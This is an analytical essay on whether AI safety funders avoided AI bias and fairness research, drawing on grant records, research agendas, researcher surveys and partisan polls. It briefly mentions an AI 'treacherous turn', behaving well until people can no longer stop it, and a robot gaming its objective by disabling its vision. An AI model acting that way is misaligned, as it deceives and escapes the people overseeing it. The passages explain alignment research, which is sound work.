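In November 2024, Muehlhauser responded in *lukeprog's Quick takes* (lukeprog, 2024), where he tried to correct what he saw as misconceptions about his team's grants. He pointed out that any funder turns down most of what it sees, and said that Coefficient regularly recommended right-of-center policy work to donors other than Good Ventures. A reader asked whether to infer anything from his not saying the same of Good Ventures.

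Muehlhauser then confirmed a restriction, saying Good Ventures had told Coefficient "some time ago" that it didn't consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-center AI policy advocacy. He called the boundaries fuzzy, expected they might change, and said they were very different from what Habryka had described. He said Good Ventures did fund work that involved Republicans, such as the Horizon fellowship, which places technology experts in congressional offices of both parties.

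He also argued that the restriction hardly mattered, because good projects were scarcer than money. His team had looked for right-of-center policy groups for years and found only a few that seemed likely to reduce catastrophic risk enough. Millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, were available for more. Habryka doubted this. He estimated that Good Ventures provided at least 95% of the giving that Coefficient influenced, which Muehlhauser disputed. Habryka also thought Coefficient's staff never met most of the people who could do such work.

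One weakness in the argument from scarcity is that a restriction can cause some of the scarcity that makes it look harmless. Someone who wants to start a conservative AI policy group must first decide whether to quit a job, and is less likely to quit if the field's largest donor seems closed to the idea. Muehlhauser's invitation to apply was a sensible remedy, but it could only reach people who read the discussion or heard about it.

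Habryka tried to check his claim by giving an AI model a list of Coefficient's 2024 grants and asking it to find American policy organizations right of center. It found none. When another reader suggested asking the same question about the left, the model picked out 11 of 151 grants, worth $6.4 million, or about 4% of the money. The test was crude, and Habryka was not impressed with the answer. The 11 included grants to two groups that campaign for more housing, which the other reader thought belonged to neither side, and grants for several projects on foreign aid or plant-based food. None of the 11 was about AI, so even a generous search for left-leaning policy grants found no support for AI ethics.

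In October 2025 Coefficient announced that Good Ventures would consider a wider range of right-of-center AI policy work, case by case. Republicans then held the presidency and both houses of Congress, so a wish for influence in Washington could explain the change. The donors may also have become more willing to fund controversial work in general, since the same announcement reopened Good Ventures to work on digital minds and studies of humanity's long-term future, which would do little to win influence with Republicans. Coefficient did not consider this a huge change because it was already working more with other donors.

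#### What the restriction implies about ethics grants

A funder that wanted to avoid every partisan label would have been as wary of the left as of the right. Good Ventures has announced no matching restriction on left-of-center advocacy, and Moskovitz is a prominent Democratic donor. Its conduct looks more like that of a donor who has political commitments and didn't want to fund the other side's advocacy, or didn't want his friends to see him fund it. If Moskovitz had mainly feared that Republicans would see AI safety as progressive, conservative policy groups would have been among his first choices for funding.

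The staff behaved differently from the donor. Muehlhauser's team spent years looking for conservative grantees and took the proposals to other donors when Good Ventures wouldn't pay. This is good evidence that people at Coefficient wanted support from both parties. The "funder" in such explanations can therefore be two groups with different politics, one that chooses the proposals and one that pays for them.

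Moskovitz explained his thinking in comments under the 2024 announcement, from an account he has since deleted. When other readers suggested that he was worried about giving outsiders material for attacks, he replied that the attacks he had in mind came from effective altruists. He also said he would bear some of the non-financial burdens of giving but not others. He accepted "anxiety about potential retribution" for his national political work because he was convinced the work mattered. He wasn't yet convinced about insect welfare and would rather see someone else take it over.

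This suggests that political risk and low priority combine to deter funders. Moskovitz accepted a serious political risk for a cause he believed in, but a little trouble put him off a cause he doubted. Fear of a label alone doesn't explain this, since he feared retribution and carried on. A donor with his outlook who considers bias research a lesser problem might decline to fund it after one unpleasant headline, and it would then be hard to tell whether politics or priorities were the reason.

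### SFF's Fairness and Freedom tracks

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), by contrast, invited applications under the headings of fairness and freedom in 2024, when "woke AI" was already in use as an insult, and gave each heading its own reviewers. *Freedom and Fairness Tracks* gives a political reason for this. In the current climate, one side or the other ends up as the main champion of certain values, and such values are hard to represent through bipartisan consensus even if everyone would benefit from them. SFF regards fairness and freedom as compatible and thinks they only happen to look left-leaning or right-leaning now. It wants strong supporters of each value to apply and to have their proposals judged by people who share it.

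SFF agrees with the advocates of distance that certain subjects have become associated with a political side. They would stop funding such a subject, but SFF funds two, associated with opposite sides, and says that it endorses neither party's program. This partly answers the worry about labels, because SFF's funding for free speech and private property is evidence against calling it progressive.

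Each round has twelve reviewers, whom SFF calls recommenders, with six in the main group, three in the freedom group and three in the fairness group. For every application that interests them, they enter how valuable the first dollars would be and how fast the value falls as the grant grows. Jaan Tallinn, the donor, enters similar figures for how much he wants to defer to each reviewer. A computer program calculates the grants from these figures, and Tallinn can adjust the result. All three groups may consider every eligible application.

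The process favors applicants that at least one reviewer is excited about over those that everyone finds acceptable. In 2025, for example, a Cornell University laboratory led by Angelina Wang, who studies bias in machine learning, got $170,000 on the recommendation of the Fairness reviewers and nothing from the others. Under a committee vote, nine indifferent members could have outvoted three enthusiastic ones.

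The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) and *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) show that the money did not follow the headings closely. The amounts are in millions of dollars, and the fourth row comes from a simulated reviewer that averages the views of the other twelve.

| Who recommended the money | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
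| Main reviewers | 11.78 | 14.97 |
| Freedom reviewers | 3.29 | 13.99 |
| Fairness reviewers | 2.26 | 1.80 |
| Simulated average reviewer | 1.69 | 3.58 |
| Total | 19.01 | 34.33 |

SFF had expected each special group to direct $2 million to $4 million, but in 2025 the Freedom reviewers directed almost eight times as much as the Fairness reviewers. This gap is weak evidence of a large preference for the right-leaning value, because most of the Freedom reviewers' money went to ordinary safety organizations. Their three largest recommendations, none of them for a conservative cause, were $1.56 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, $1.0 million for a research program on intelligent behavior, and $749,000 for a technology and security center at the RAND Corporation.

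SFF warns that reviewers crossed the boundaries between tracks so often in 2025 that the totals by reviewer are less informative than they seem. It therefore also sorted the money by whether applicants said they were aiming at fairness, freedom, both or neither. Applicants aiming at neither got $18.91 million, those aiming at both got $10.71 million, and those aiming only at fairness got $3.6 million, about three times the $1.11 million that went to those aiming only at freedom. At least half of that $3.6 million must have come from outside the Fairness group.

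The fund supports the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, which received $518,000 in 2024 and $777,000 in 2025. The main reviewers recommended most of this money, and each year they recommended more than the Freedom reviewers did. Good Ventures might have considered such a grant outside its limits in 2024.

#### From 2024 to 2026

Money from the Fairness reviewers fell from 12% of the total in 2024 to 5% in 2025. SFF gives no reason for the fall. It might reflect political caution after Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025, but the way applications enter the round could also explain it.

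Before a round begins, members of a separate panel can award small advances called speculation grants, which guarantee that an applicant will be considered. In 2024, nine successful applicants had no advance. The Fairness reviewers had recommended eight of them, including nearly all the university laboratories on their group's list. These eight accounted for 83% of the money the Fairness reviewers directed. In 2025, almost every applicant they supported already had an advance. If it had become harder by then to be considered without one, the reviewers may have had fewer unfamiliar applicants to choose from, even if nobody's politics had changed.

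The eight also suggest that separate reviewers made a difference. The panel had not backed these applicants, and the main reviewers recommended nothing for them. They got money because three people with a different outlook could direct some. The Survival and Flourishing Fund anticipated this in its *SFF-2024 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* (2024), where it told the panel that proposals that might not have won money in the past could now be considered. This does not show whether earlier reviewers had disliked such proposals for their politics, doubted their importance, or never received any.

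In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund kept both special tracks, and it still invited fairness applications for work against unfair discrimination and for "inclusivity and diversity" in power over AI. It also opened a separate climate change round with a budget of $2 million to $4 million. A funder afraid of being labeled progressive would have removed this language and chosen a different new cause.

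### How much went to research on bias

Most of SFF's fairness money went to work that had little to do with biased algorithms, because the fund defines fairness much more broadly. It calls a society fair when "morally arbitrary facts" don't avoidably determine people's life chances. Its call for applications lists four aims: giving the world's majority power over how AI affects them, resisting monopoly in advanced AI, preventing conflict and abuse that rest on unfair discrimination, and widening representation in AI's governance and benefits. Bias in automated decisions fits most naturally under the third. A study of whether two companies will control the world's best models fits under the second, and might appeal to conservatives as much as to progressives.

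In 2025 the Fairness reviewers gave their largest recommendation, $318,000, to the Centre for the Governance of AI, a safety-minded policy institute. They gave $195,000 to the AI & Democracy Foundation and $170,000 to FAR AI, a technical safety laboratory. Wang's laboratory at Cornell, the only grantee that clearly specializes in bias, received $170,000, about 9% of what the Fairness reviewers directed and 0.5% of the whole round.

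The 2024 list has more such grants. Emma Pierson at Berkeley, who uses machine learning to study inequality and health care, got $365,000. A University of Rhode Island laboratory that studies machine learning in social settings got $163,000. The two grants total $528,000, or 2.8% of the round. The total rises to about $1.1 million, or 6%, if it includes Brown University's AI Governance Lab, an organization called JUSTICE, and $5,000 for Foxglove, a British legal group that challenges how governments and companies use technology. The larger figure is probably too high, since a governance laboratory does much besides research on bias.

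These counts could be too high or too low. SFF described every grant as general support, so recipients could spend the money as they liked, and a safety organization may have done some work on bias with money from the main reviewers. Organizations' names are also a poor guide to their work. A youth-led advocacy group appears as Encode Justice in the 2024 list and as Encode AI in the 2025 list. It got nothing from the Fairness reviewers in either year, but the Freedom reviewers recommended $504,000 for it in 2025. The lists don't show whether the group dropped "Justice" because it sounded left-wing.

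The Fairness reviewers' choices are evidence against a purely political explanation for small budgets for bias research. Two of the three reviewers in 2025, Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, had studied the division between safety and ethics research and had no evident reason to avoid either. SFF chose the reviewers to champion fairness, but they put most of the money into governance and technical safety. They may have received few good proposals on bias, or thought that the distribution of power over AI was a more important part of fairness.

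SFF's Fairness reviewers directed a total of about $4.1 million in two years, less than 3% of what Coefficient spent on technical safety in 2025 alone. SFF shows that a safety donor can support fairness openly, but the safety field's budget depends far more on Coefficient, which has no comparable program.

### Refusals leave few traces

No major AI safety funder is known to have said that it declined to fund research on bias because of the research's politics. SFF comes closest when it admits that seeking bipartisan agreement can leave some values underrepresented, but it says this in general terms and doesn't describe turning down a proposal. Berger and Oehlsen's principle of bipartisanship would give a grantmaker grounds for such a refusal, but they don't report one.

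Grant lists leave out rejected applications, which would be the most useful evidence. If Coefficient had received forty good proposals on bias and refused them all, its list would look the same as if it had received none. Muehlhauser makes the related point that outsiders can't infer why his organization declined to fund someone from the decision alone. Applicants often don't learn the reason either, and a grantmaker with a political reason could truthfully cite lack of time or strong competition instead.

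Habryka thought that Coefficient never explicitly told grantees to avoid controversy, but that people inferred this from who lost funding. When he told Moskovitz that staff and grantees had become more guarded, Moskovitz accepted that his decisions had had "a chilling effect" but said he had not intended one. A bias researcher might similarly decide not to apply after concluding that a safety funder would not be interested. There would be no record of that decision, and the funder might never know about it.

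Muehlhauser confirmed Good Ventures' restriction on right-of-center advocacy only after a reader noticed that he had left it out of a careful public statement. A similar informal limit on bias research could exist without appearing in essays or annual letters. However, Coefficient's critics had looked hard for such limits. Habryka made long lists of people and subjects that he believed it would no longer fund, including research on intelligence enhancement, summer programs for gifted students and most of the writers who founded the field. He did not list bias research. This is only weak evidence that no such limit existed, because he and his readers came from the safety side and had little reason to ask what happened to ethics proposals.

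## Winning the respect of machine-learning researchers

Funders left few records of political motives for avoiding ethics work, but they wrote openly about technical credibility. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), explained why his organization would put more senior staff time into AI that year than into any other cause. He also thought a donor could easily do harm in this field.

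In one of Karnofsky's two examples, a donor raises the profile of AI risk, and journalists write exaggerated stories that lead to premature regulation. Researchers who oppose the regulation then become hostile to any discussion of risk. In the other, a donor pays for lines of research that leading researchers had no part in choosing, and people take all research on risk less seriously. Neither example involves a political party. Karnofsky thought that government regulation of AI in 2016 would probably be unhelpful or worse, so he shared one of the objections he expected from researchers.

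Karnofsky's remedy was to let technical people judge technical work. In 2015 Open Philanthropy helped fund a round of grants by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risk, and an expert panel chose the winners. Karnofsky wrote that Open Philanthropy would not have taken part if its own nontechnical staff had had to choose. Such a panel could still approve mathematical research on fairness.

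The essay explains why Open Philanthropy was less likely to work on job losses from automation and the inequality that might follow, though it doesn't discuss bias or fairness. Karnofsky expected this harm to develop gradually, to be less extreme than a catastrophic accident or misuse, and to be somewhat less neglected. These reasons would apply about as well to biased lending software. None of them concerns reputation, even though this was when he was most anxious about researchers' opinions. He was also willing to start with present-day problems, and suggested that research on the misuse of surveillance and drones could lead to the larger questions.

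### Thirty-five requests and twenty-five conversations

Karnofsky also tried to find out what researchers thought. Over a couple of months, his organization asked for 35 conversations with AI and machine-learning researchers it didn't know well, making a particular effort to reach skeptics. It held 25, about three-quarters of them with tenure-track academics or senior researchers at private laboratories and the rest with students or junior researchers.

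The staff met fewer strong skeptics than they had expected. Most of the researchers had spent little time on the subject and, so far as they had views, seemed generally supportive. A couple were highly skeptical, and a few prominent researchers who Karnofsky suspected were also highly skeptical declined to talk.

If "a couple" means two, the share of strong skeptics could be anywhere from 6% (2 of 35), if none of the ten missing conversations was with one, to 34% (12 of 35), if all ten were. Neither figure would describe the whole field, because Open Philanthropy picked the 35 itself. People also tend to be polite to an organization that may soon give out grants. The conversations were confidential, so outsiders can't check the summary. Support from people who have hardly thought about a subject may also not last. The exercise made Karnofsky slightly more positive about his plans, and he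 didn't claim much for it.

Karnofsky's account suggests that a donor could talk to senior researchers about catastrophic risk in 2016 without most of them objecting. It isn't evidence of how they would have reacted to a donor who also funded work on bias, because he doesn't report that anyone raised the subject.

### An agenda about a cleaning robot

In June 2016, six researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), a research agenda that closely matched Karnofsky's hopes. The paper explains most of its ideas through an imaginary robot that cleans an office. The robot might knock over a vase to clean faster, switch off its vision so that it sees no mess, or experiment by putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. It has to learn what its owners want although it can only ask them occasionally, and habits that were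 safe in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor. For each problem, the paper proposes experiments that researchers could start at once.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) was written with a technical audience in mind. In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (2016), Chris Olah wrote that most earlier discussion had been "very hypothetical and speculative" and that concerns needed grounding in real machine-learning research. In a short post with the same title as the paper, Karnofsky (2016) said that four of the paper's authors were friends and technical advisors of Open Philanthropy. He recommended the paper to anyone who wanted to know what research his organization would be most excited to fund.

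The agenda discusses fairness in two places. Its introduction "strongly support[s]" work on privacy, security, fairness, economics and policy, but limits the agenda to accidents, meaning unintended harm from badly designed systems. A section near the end lists related problems and gives references for each: privacy, fairness, security, abuse, transparency and policy. The agenda calls research on these topics urgent and promising and expects it to overlap usefully with research on accidents.

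"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" doesn't seem to have set fairness aside for political reasons, since it also set aside security, abuse and transparency, which were not left-wing subjects. Safety funders later paid for work on all three, and Karnofsky's essay had already listed transparency among the technical problems worth attention. Amodei and colleagues treated transparency and fairness as equally respectable, so a wish for researchers' respect doesn't explain well why the funder took up only transparency. A better explanation is a judgment about stakes, since understanding how a model works may help prevent a catastrophic accident, while equalizing its error rates probably won't.

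"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" keeps much more distance from people who worried about superintelligence than from fairness researchers. It says that extreme scenarios can lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision", and it describes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's work as more philosophical than its own, with little focus on modern machine learning. It makes no comparable criticism of fairness research, so if any neighboring field seemed like a potential embarrassment, it was probably this older part of the safety movement.

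One of their proposed experiments comes close to fairness research. They suggest training a speech recognizer on a standard dataset and then testing whether its confidence reflects its likely accuracy on other recordings, including noisy and accented speech. Speech recognizers of the time performed poorly on such recordings and were usually overconfident in their wrong answers. A fairness researcher could run nearly the same test to find which groups of speakers the system recognizes poorly. Researchers could therefore study unequal errors within an agenda that the largest safety funder publicly admired, provided they described the errors as a problem of unfamiliar data.

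### What Hendrycks kept implicit

Five years later, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) updated the agenda under four headings: robustness (withstanding attacks and rare events), monitoring (detecting misuse and hidden faults), alignment (giving models goals that match human values) and systemic safety (the setting in which people use models, including computer security). Dan Hendrycks was a doctoral student at Berkeley with an Open Philanthropy fellowship, and two of his three co-authors had also worked on the 2016 agenda. Like its predecessor, the paper strongly supports research on fairness, privacy, ethics and policy but omits it as beyond its scope.

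Hendrycks explained in the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of safety research, that the paper was written for machine-learning researchers. It therefore avoided terms such as "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people). He thought research only about AGI was "a nonstarter" for most academics and many people in industry. He and his co-authors left the risk of extinction implicit, hinted at it, or wrote "permanent catastrophe".

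The paper argues, for example, that an honest model gives the people who monitor it a more accurate picture of what it believes. In the newsletter, Hendrycks adds that honesty could prevent many "treacherous turns", in which an AI system behaves well until people can no longer stop it. Both reasons are sincere and support the same experiments, but a professor who read only the paper would have missed the one that mattered most to many safety researchers. In *Pragmatic AI Safety*, a series of posts for people who already worried about extinction, Hendrycks and a co-author said openly that much of the academic audience wouldn't have been receptive to a full discussion of that risk.

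Hendrycks wanted more than a third of machine-learning researchers to work on safety, and he planned to attract them with interesting problems and prestige instead of philosophical arguments. He warned that the safety community would fail to grow if it ignored near-term concerns or sneered at people whose problems matter for both present and future systems. His example was adversarial robustness, a model's ability to resist inputs designed to fool it. He didn't mention fairness, and a study of biased lending might not have met his condition that the work also help with long-term safety. But a field that hopes to recruit thousands of researchers has a reason not to offend people who already study AI's harms.

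Hendrycks and his co-authors engaged openly with AI ethics. They wrote that policy and governance work would be "integral to safe deployment", and in support they cited two prominent works in AI ethics, a critique of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues and a study of the values in machine-learning papers by Abeba Birhane and colleagues. They gave the equitable distribution of vaccines and "the rights of people with different orientations" as examples of moral questions that people have had to face in recent decades. In May 2023 Hendrycks summarized the agenda for readers of the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. He probably would have done none of this if he had thought that contact with ethics would damage safety's scientific standing.

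A remark in *Pragmatic AI Safety* comes closest to the suspected motive. After each research topic, the paper lists criticisms that people make of it, without necessarily agreeing with them. One is that "alignment" should not be associated with ethics because this would intimidate technical researchers, and that safety researchers should instead talk about "task preferences", such as which of two summaries a reader likes better. "Ethics" here means teaching models to make moral decisions, not research on discrimination. Hendrycks and his co-author recommended teaching models to make moral decisions anyway, but the criticism suggests that some people in the field thought the word "ethics" could put off engineers.

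### Would a link with fairness have helped?

Fairness research was better established than safety research in machine learning for much of this period. Amodei and colleagues already cited six papers on fairness in 2016. By 2021 the field had its own well-known conference, and its papers also appeared at general machine-learning conferences. Companies treated addressing bias as a normal part of responsible engineering. In 2022, for example, OpenAI warned that its image generator DALL-E 2 could reinforce stereotypes, noting that it tended to draw flight attendants as women and builders as men.

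AI safety had a much worse reputation than AI ethics. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, the AI professor David Krueger recalls that until quite recently most academics wrote off alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models work, compares their suspicion to how people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion. Safety might have gained from an alliance with ethics, which already had university posts and company teams.

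In a 2022 online discussion, a researcher who had started out at a large technology company's AI laboratory said that talking about the dangers of AGI there was a faux pas, even over lunch. Colleagues might think the speaker was "anti-woke" and cared more about imaginary machines than about people who were already suffering. The researcher hoped that alignment would one day have the status that fairness and accountability already had. If this laboratory was typical, AI safety's reputation among researchers suffered from an association with the political right, and avoiding fairness work could only strengthen that association.

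Other safety advocates gave a partly similar account that year. They wrote that machine-learning researchers neglected safety partly because they disliked talk of AGI, associated safety with people who held other strange ideas, and felt that it competed with more popular causes such as climate change and inequality. Safety researchers have also noticed that most work relevant to extinction bears on smaller safety and ethics problems too, so researchers are more likely to justify it by citing the smaller problems, which is sensible when those are more respectable.

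But the same researcher from the technology company thought that most engineers would rather not think about ethics at work and do so grudgingly, because their colleagues reward it and punish its absence. The researcher's example was an open letter in which prominent researchers condemned a programmer who had trained a chatbot on hateful posts from 4chan and used it to post more than 30,000 messages there. The researcher had mixed feelings about the letter but thought it showed what the field accepts as its moral responsibility. If much of the support for ethics work depends on social reward, a safety funder who funded it might gain public approval but also cause some private resentment.

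Others were openly hostile. One participant said an alliance with diversity activism would not help safety, and complained that a reader of OpenAI's warnings would think stereotypes about flight attendants were among the biggest dangers of AI. In a separate discussion, a commenter said that some mainstream machine-learning researchers with no connection to safety criticize AI ethics harshly, and usually unfairly. Fairness grants could have lowered a funder's standing with those researchers.

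Nearly all this testimony comes from people who care about safety and are guessing at the feelings of colleagues who don't, so we can't tell from it how many researchers resent ethics work or how many respect it. It does suggest that being associated with ethics work would have lowered a funder's standing with some researchers and raised it with others, which makes credibility a weak reason to avoid fairness work unless a funder knew which group was larger.

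The researcher from the technology company also posed a hypothetical in which the share of capable machine-learning researchers who accept responsibility for alignment triples, but all the new people care more about protecting marginalized groups than about protecting open debate. Would this make a good outcome more likely? Anyone who says no is objecting to the new people's politics, or to what they might do to the field. The objection can no longer be that fairness would damage safety's credibility, since in this example the recruits have already joined.

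Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024) describes a two-day meeting in November 2023 that brought safety researchers together with researchers on fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics. One workshop doesn't establish how the wider field would respond to joint funding, but it does show that a major university didn't consider it disreputable to combine the two.

### Money outside the universities

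Funders' later spending is hard to explain if academic respect was their main aim. According to Transformer, companies and nonprofits increasingly do the work to make AI models safe, and much of it appears online without peer review, including on LessWrong. Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish at the usual conferences. They said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they didn't know how to write such papers, or they were too busy and nobody wanted to write them.

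This does the kind of harm Karnofsky feared. Researchers who study language processing complained that newcomers to interpretability, many of them trained by safety programs, ignore mainstream venues and rediscover existing methods. Krueger has warned that some claims on LessWrong make established academics think its users are confident about things they don't understand. Donors with ties to effective altruism, including Coefficient, pay for much of this separate system. Coefficient is also Transformer's main funder, which makes the article's criticism of the system more credible.

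The donors may have decided that speed mattered more than academic standing. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety nonprofit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years in other fields. That is a reasonable case for skipping peer review, but a funder that accepts this much damage to its standing for speed can't easily argue that a few fairness grants would have been too damaging.

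Safety's standing rose anyway. By late 2025 Saphra was calling it a "super, super hot topic" among students, and applications to MATS, a program that pairs new safety researchers with mentors, had grown about twentyfold in three years. Progress in AI is a simpler explanation for the rise than safety funders' avoidance of fairness work throughout this period. Transformer connects the change with the spread of the idea that AI could transform society, and students would have noticed ChatGPT whether or not foundations funded bias research.

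### What surveys of researchers asked

The usual source for AI researchers' views on extinction is a 2023 survey of 2,778 of them by Katja Grace and colleagues. One question, quoted in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, which is higher because a minority gave very large numbers. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports a mean of 14.4% from a 2023 survey for extinction within 100 years, so a time limit may lower the answer slightly.

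Who answers a survey can matter far more than how the question is worded. When the organizers of a public event at Harvard asked their audience a similar question beforehand, the mean answer was 50.5%. People attend such events because the subject interests them, and the same may be true, to a lesser degree, of researchers who agree to fill in a survey about the future of AI.

At least half of those who answered the 2023 question put the risk at 5% or more, which suggests that extinction was no longer an unmentionable subject among researchers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) notes that many of the field's most notable scientists had also signed a public statement in May 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Hendrycks's careful wording may have been good judgment in 2021, but the reason for it had weakened considerably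 within two years.

The 2025 paper surveyed AI experts about why they disagree. Many were highly skilled in machine learning but knew little about the main ideas of AI safety, and those who knew least were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning the arguments may have made people worry, or people who were already worried may have sought out the arguments. If learning the arguments made people worry, a funder who wanted researchers' support would do better to explain its ideas than to worry about which other fields it funded.

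In the most recent large study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts from several countries rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. The study used the Delphi method, in which participants usually see a summary of the group's answers before they answer again. The five risks the experts expected to cause the most severe harm over the next five years were dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, the concentration of power, and false information; discrimination was not among them.

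This only partly supports funders who say they ignore bias because other risks are worse, since ethics researchers also study false information and concentrated power. The bar for a catastrophe was also fairly low, as $100 billion in financial losses would count. On that definition, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 under business as usual. Some of the experts were also from outside machine learning. More importantly, an engineer can think biased hiring software is much less dangerous than a cyberattack and still regard fairness papers as good science.

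Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that researchers who define AI safety broadly when asked may still treat bias as marginal in practice, so even a direct question about bias might get misleading answers.

None of these surveys measures the effect of being associated with AI ethics work, and nobody is known to have run a suitable experiment. A fairly easy one would be a survey that describes the same safety program to everyone but tells a random half that the program also funds research on racial and gender bias. It could then ask whether the program's research is likely to be sound, and whether the respondent would apply for a grant or advise a student to join. If about half of researchers approve of the program without the extra sentence, a survey of 2,778 people would have an 80% chance of detecting a change of about five percentage points in either direction. With 1,321 people, the change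 would have to be about eight points for the same chance of detection. A funder could get still better evidence by varying the description in its own calls for proposals and comparing how many applications each version brought in from established laboratories.

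## What polls and experiments show about party differences

A funder who avoids bias research to keep Republican support assumes that AI bias divides American voters by party, that catastrophic risk doesn't, and that mentioning bias makes people less willing to support work on catastrophic risk. In polls from 2025 and 2026, the parties differ in how much they worry about AI discrimination, but much less on laws against it. They differ only a little on catastrophic risk, except when pollsters ask about international cooperation or the government's record. The assumption that mentioning bias reduces support matters most to a funder's decisions, but no known published experiment has tested it.

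### Worry about bias and support for rules against it

YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects* (2026) provides the most useful comparison because it covered both discrimination and human extinction in one poll. YouGov surveyed 2,177 adult citizens between February 18 and March 1, 2026. It asked how concerned they were about technology's effects on several things, including discrimination, and about the possibility that a technology will end the human race. Seventy percent of Democrats and 44% of Republicans were very or somewhat concerned about discrimination, a gap of 26 percentage points. For extinction, the figures were 46% and 37%, a gap of 9 points.

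Each respondent saw only 15 of the 25 possible effects, so about 60% of them answered the question on discrimination. Given the smaller sample and the weighting, the 26-point gap on discrimination has a margin of error of about 9 points, and the 9-point gap on extinction has one of about 7. Discrimination therefore probably divides the parties more than extinction does. However, the questions were about technology in general, and some people may have been thinking of social media.

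Republicans were at least as likely to worry about discrimination as about extinction, and the party gap on discrimination is large because so many Democrats worry about it. The result is therefore weaker support for avoiding ethics work than the gap alone suggests. Republicans who aren't concerned about discrimination may also be indifferent to a foundation that studies it, and their indifference wouldn't hurt a safety bill.

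The parties were even more divided over the environment, with 75% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans concerned about technology's effect on it. By this measure, the climate round that the Survival and Flourishing Fund opened in 2026 was a bigger political risk than its fairness grants.

Republicans appear much more supportive of anti-bias rules in *Support for Policies to Prevent AI Discrimination and Bias* (Voss, 2026). The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, an advocacy coalition, commissioned the poll. It surveyed 1,000 adults online from May 13 to 20, 2026, with extra interviews in minority groups. Respondents said whether they favored or opposed each proposal in a list.

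| Proposal in Voss's poll | Democrats in favor | Republicans in favor | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make companies prove that AI used for jobs, loans and housing does not discriminate by race, gender or disability | 81% | 72% | 9 |
| Prevent uses of AI that would discriminate by income, race or gender | 82% | 66% | 16 |
| Test AI for racial and gender bias before its use in hiring, housing and lending | 74% | 62% | 12 |

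Some of this support is soft, because the questions mentioned no cost to businesses and gave no argument against the rules, and few people like to tell a pollster that they oppose preventing discrimination. The wording also leaves open who is being discriminated against. A Republican who thinks diversity programs treat white men unfairly could favor all three proposals, and might stop supporting them on learning that a civil-rights group wrote the questions. Even so, the poll is evidence against the idea that the words "race" and "gender" are enough to turn most Republicans against a rule on AI.

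The gap between the parties can disappear when a question doesn't mention race or gender. YouGov's *AI* (2026), a survey of 1,099 adult citizens from March 31 to April 2, found that 35% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to make unbiased decisions. The two groups may have had different biases in mind, since conservatives often complain that chatbots lean left. A funder could still use this ambiguity, because a project on whether AI systems treat people evenly, including people with different politics, might appeal to both parties without any change in its methods.

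Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) surveyed 1,756 Americans in March 2024 for *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?*, measuring ideology separately from party. Respondents rated how important certain features were when they chose an AI service, on a scale from 1 to 7. Safety, defined as measures against illegal, dangerous or harmful content, averaged 5.65, and efforts to reduce bias and ensure fairness averaged 5.54.

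Respondents also placed themselves on a seven-point scale from liberal to conservative. Each step toward the conservative end was associated with a 0.11-point lower rating of bias reduction, with party, age, sex and other factors held constant. For safety the difference was 0.04 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Advocates of distance would predict this pattern, but it is weak. The most liberal and most conservative answers are six steps apart, which amounts to about 0.7 points on bias reduction, while women rated bias reduction 0.53 points higher than men did. The paper doesn't test whether the two slopes differ from each other, and its "safety" question was about harmful content, not loss of human control.

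### Catastrophe and what to do about it

The gap on extinction in YouGov's technology poll is typical of questions about the dangers of advanced AI. A 2025 University of Massachusetts Amherst poll, reported in Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, asked whether AI will threaten the future of humanity. Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group concerned with American competitiveness, asked whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slows AI development. YouGov (2026) asked on May 9–11 about the pace of AI development, and Fox News (2026) asked on May 15–18 whether protecting the public interest should take priority.

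| Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will threaten the future of humanity (Massachusetts) | 60% | 53% | 7 |
| Keep safety and data-security rules, even if slower (Gallup) | 88% | 79% | 9 |
| AI development is moving too fast (YouGov) | 77% | 68% | 9 |
| Put protecting the public interest first (Fox News) | 83% | 77% | 6 |

Majorities of both parties gave the cautious answer to every question, but only the Massachusetts question is about catastrophe. People can think AI is moving too fast because they fear for their jobs, and Gallup's question combined safety with data security, which people support for separate reasons. The 9-point party gap in Gallup's poll is the same size as the gap on Voss's proposal that companies prove their AI doesn't discriminate. So the claim that voters agree across parties on safety but not on fairness holds for what they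 worry about. The difference between the two issues is much smaller for what voters want the government to do, and it depends on the wording of the question.

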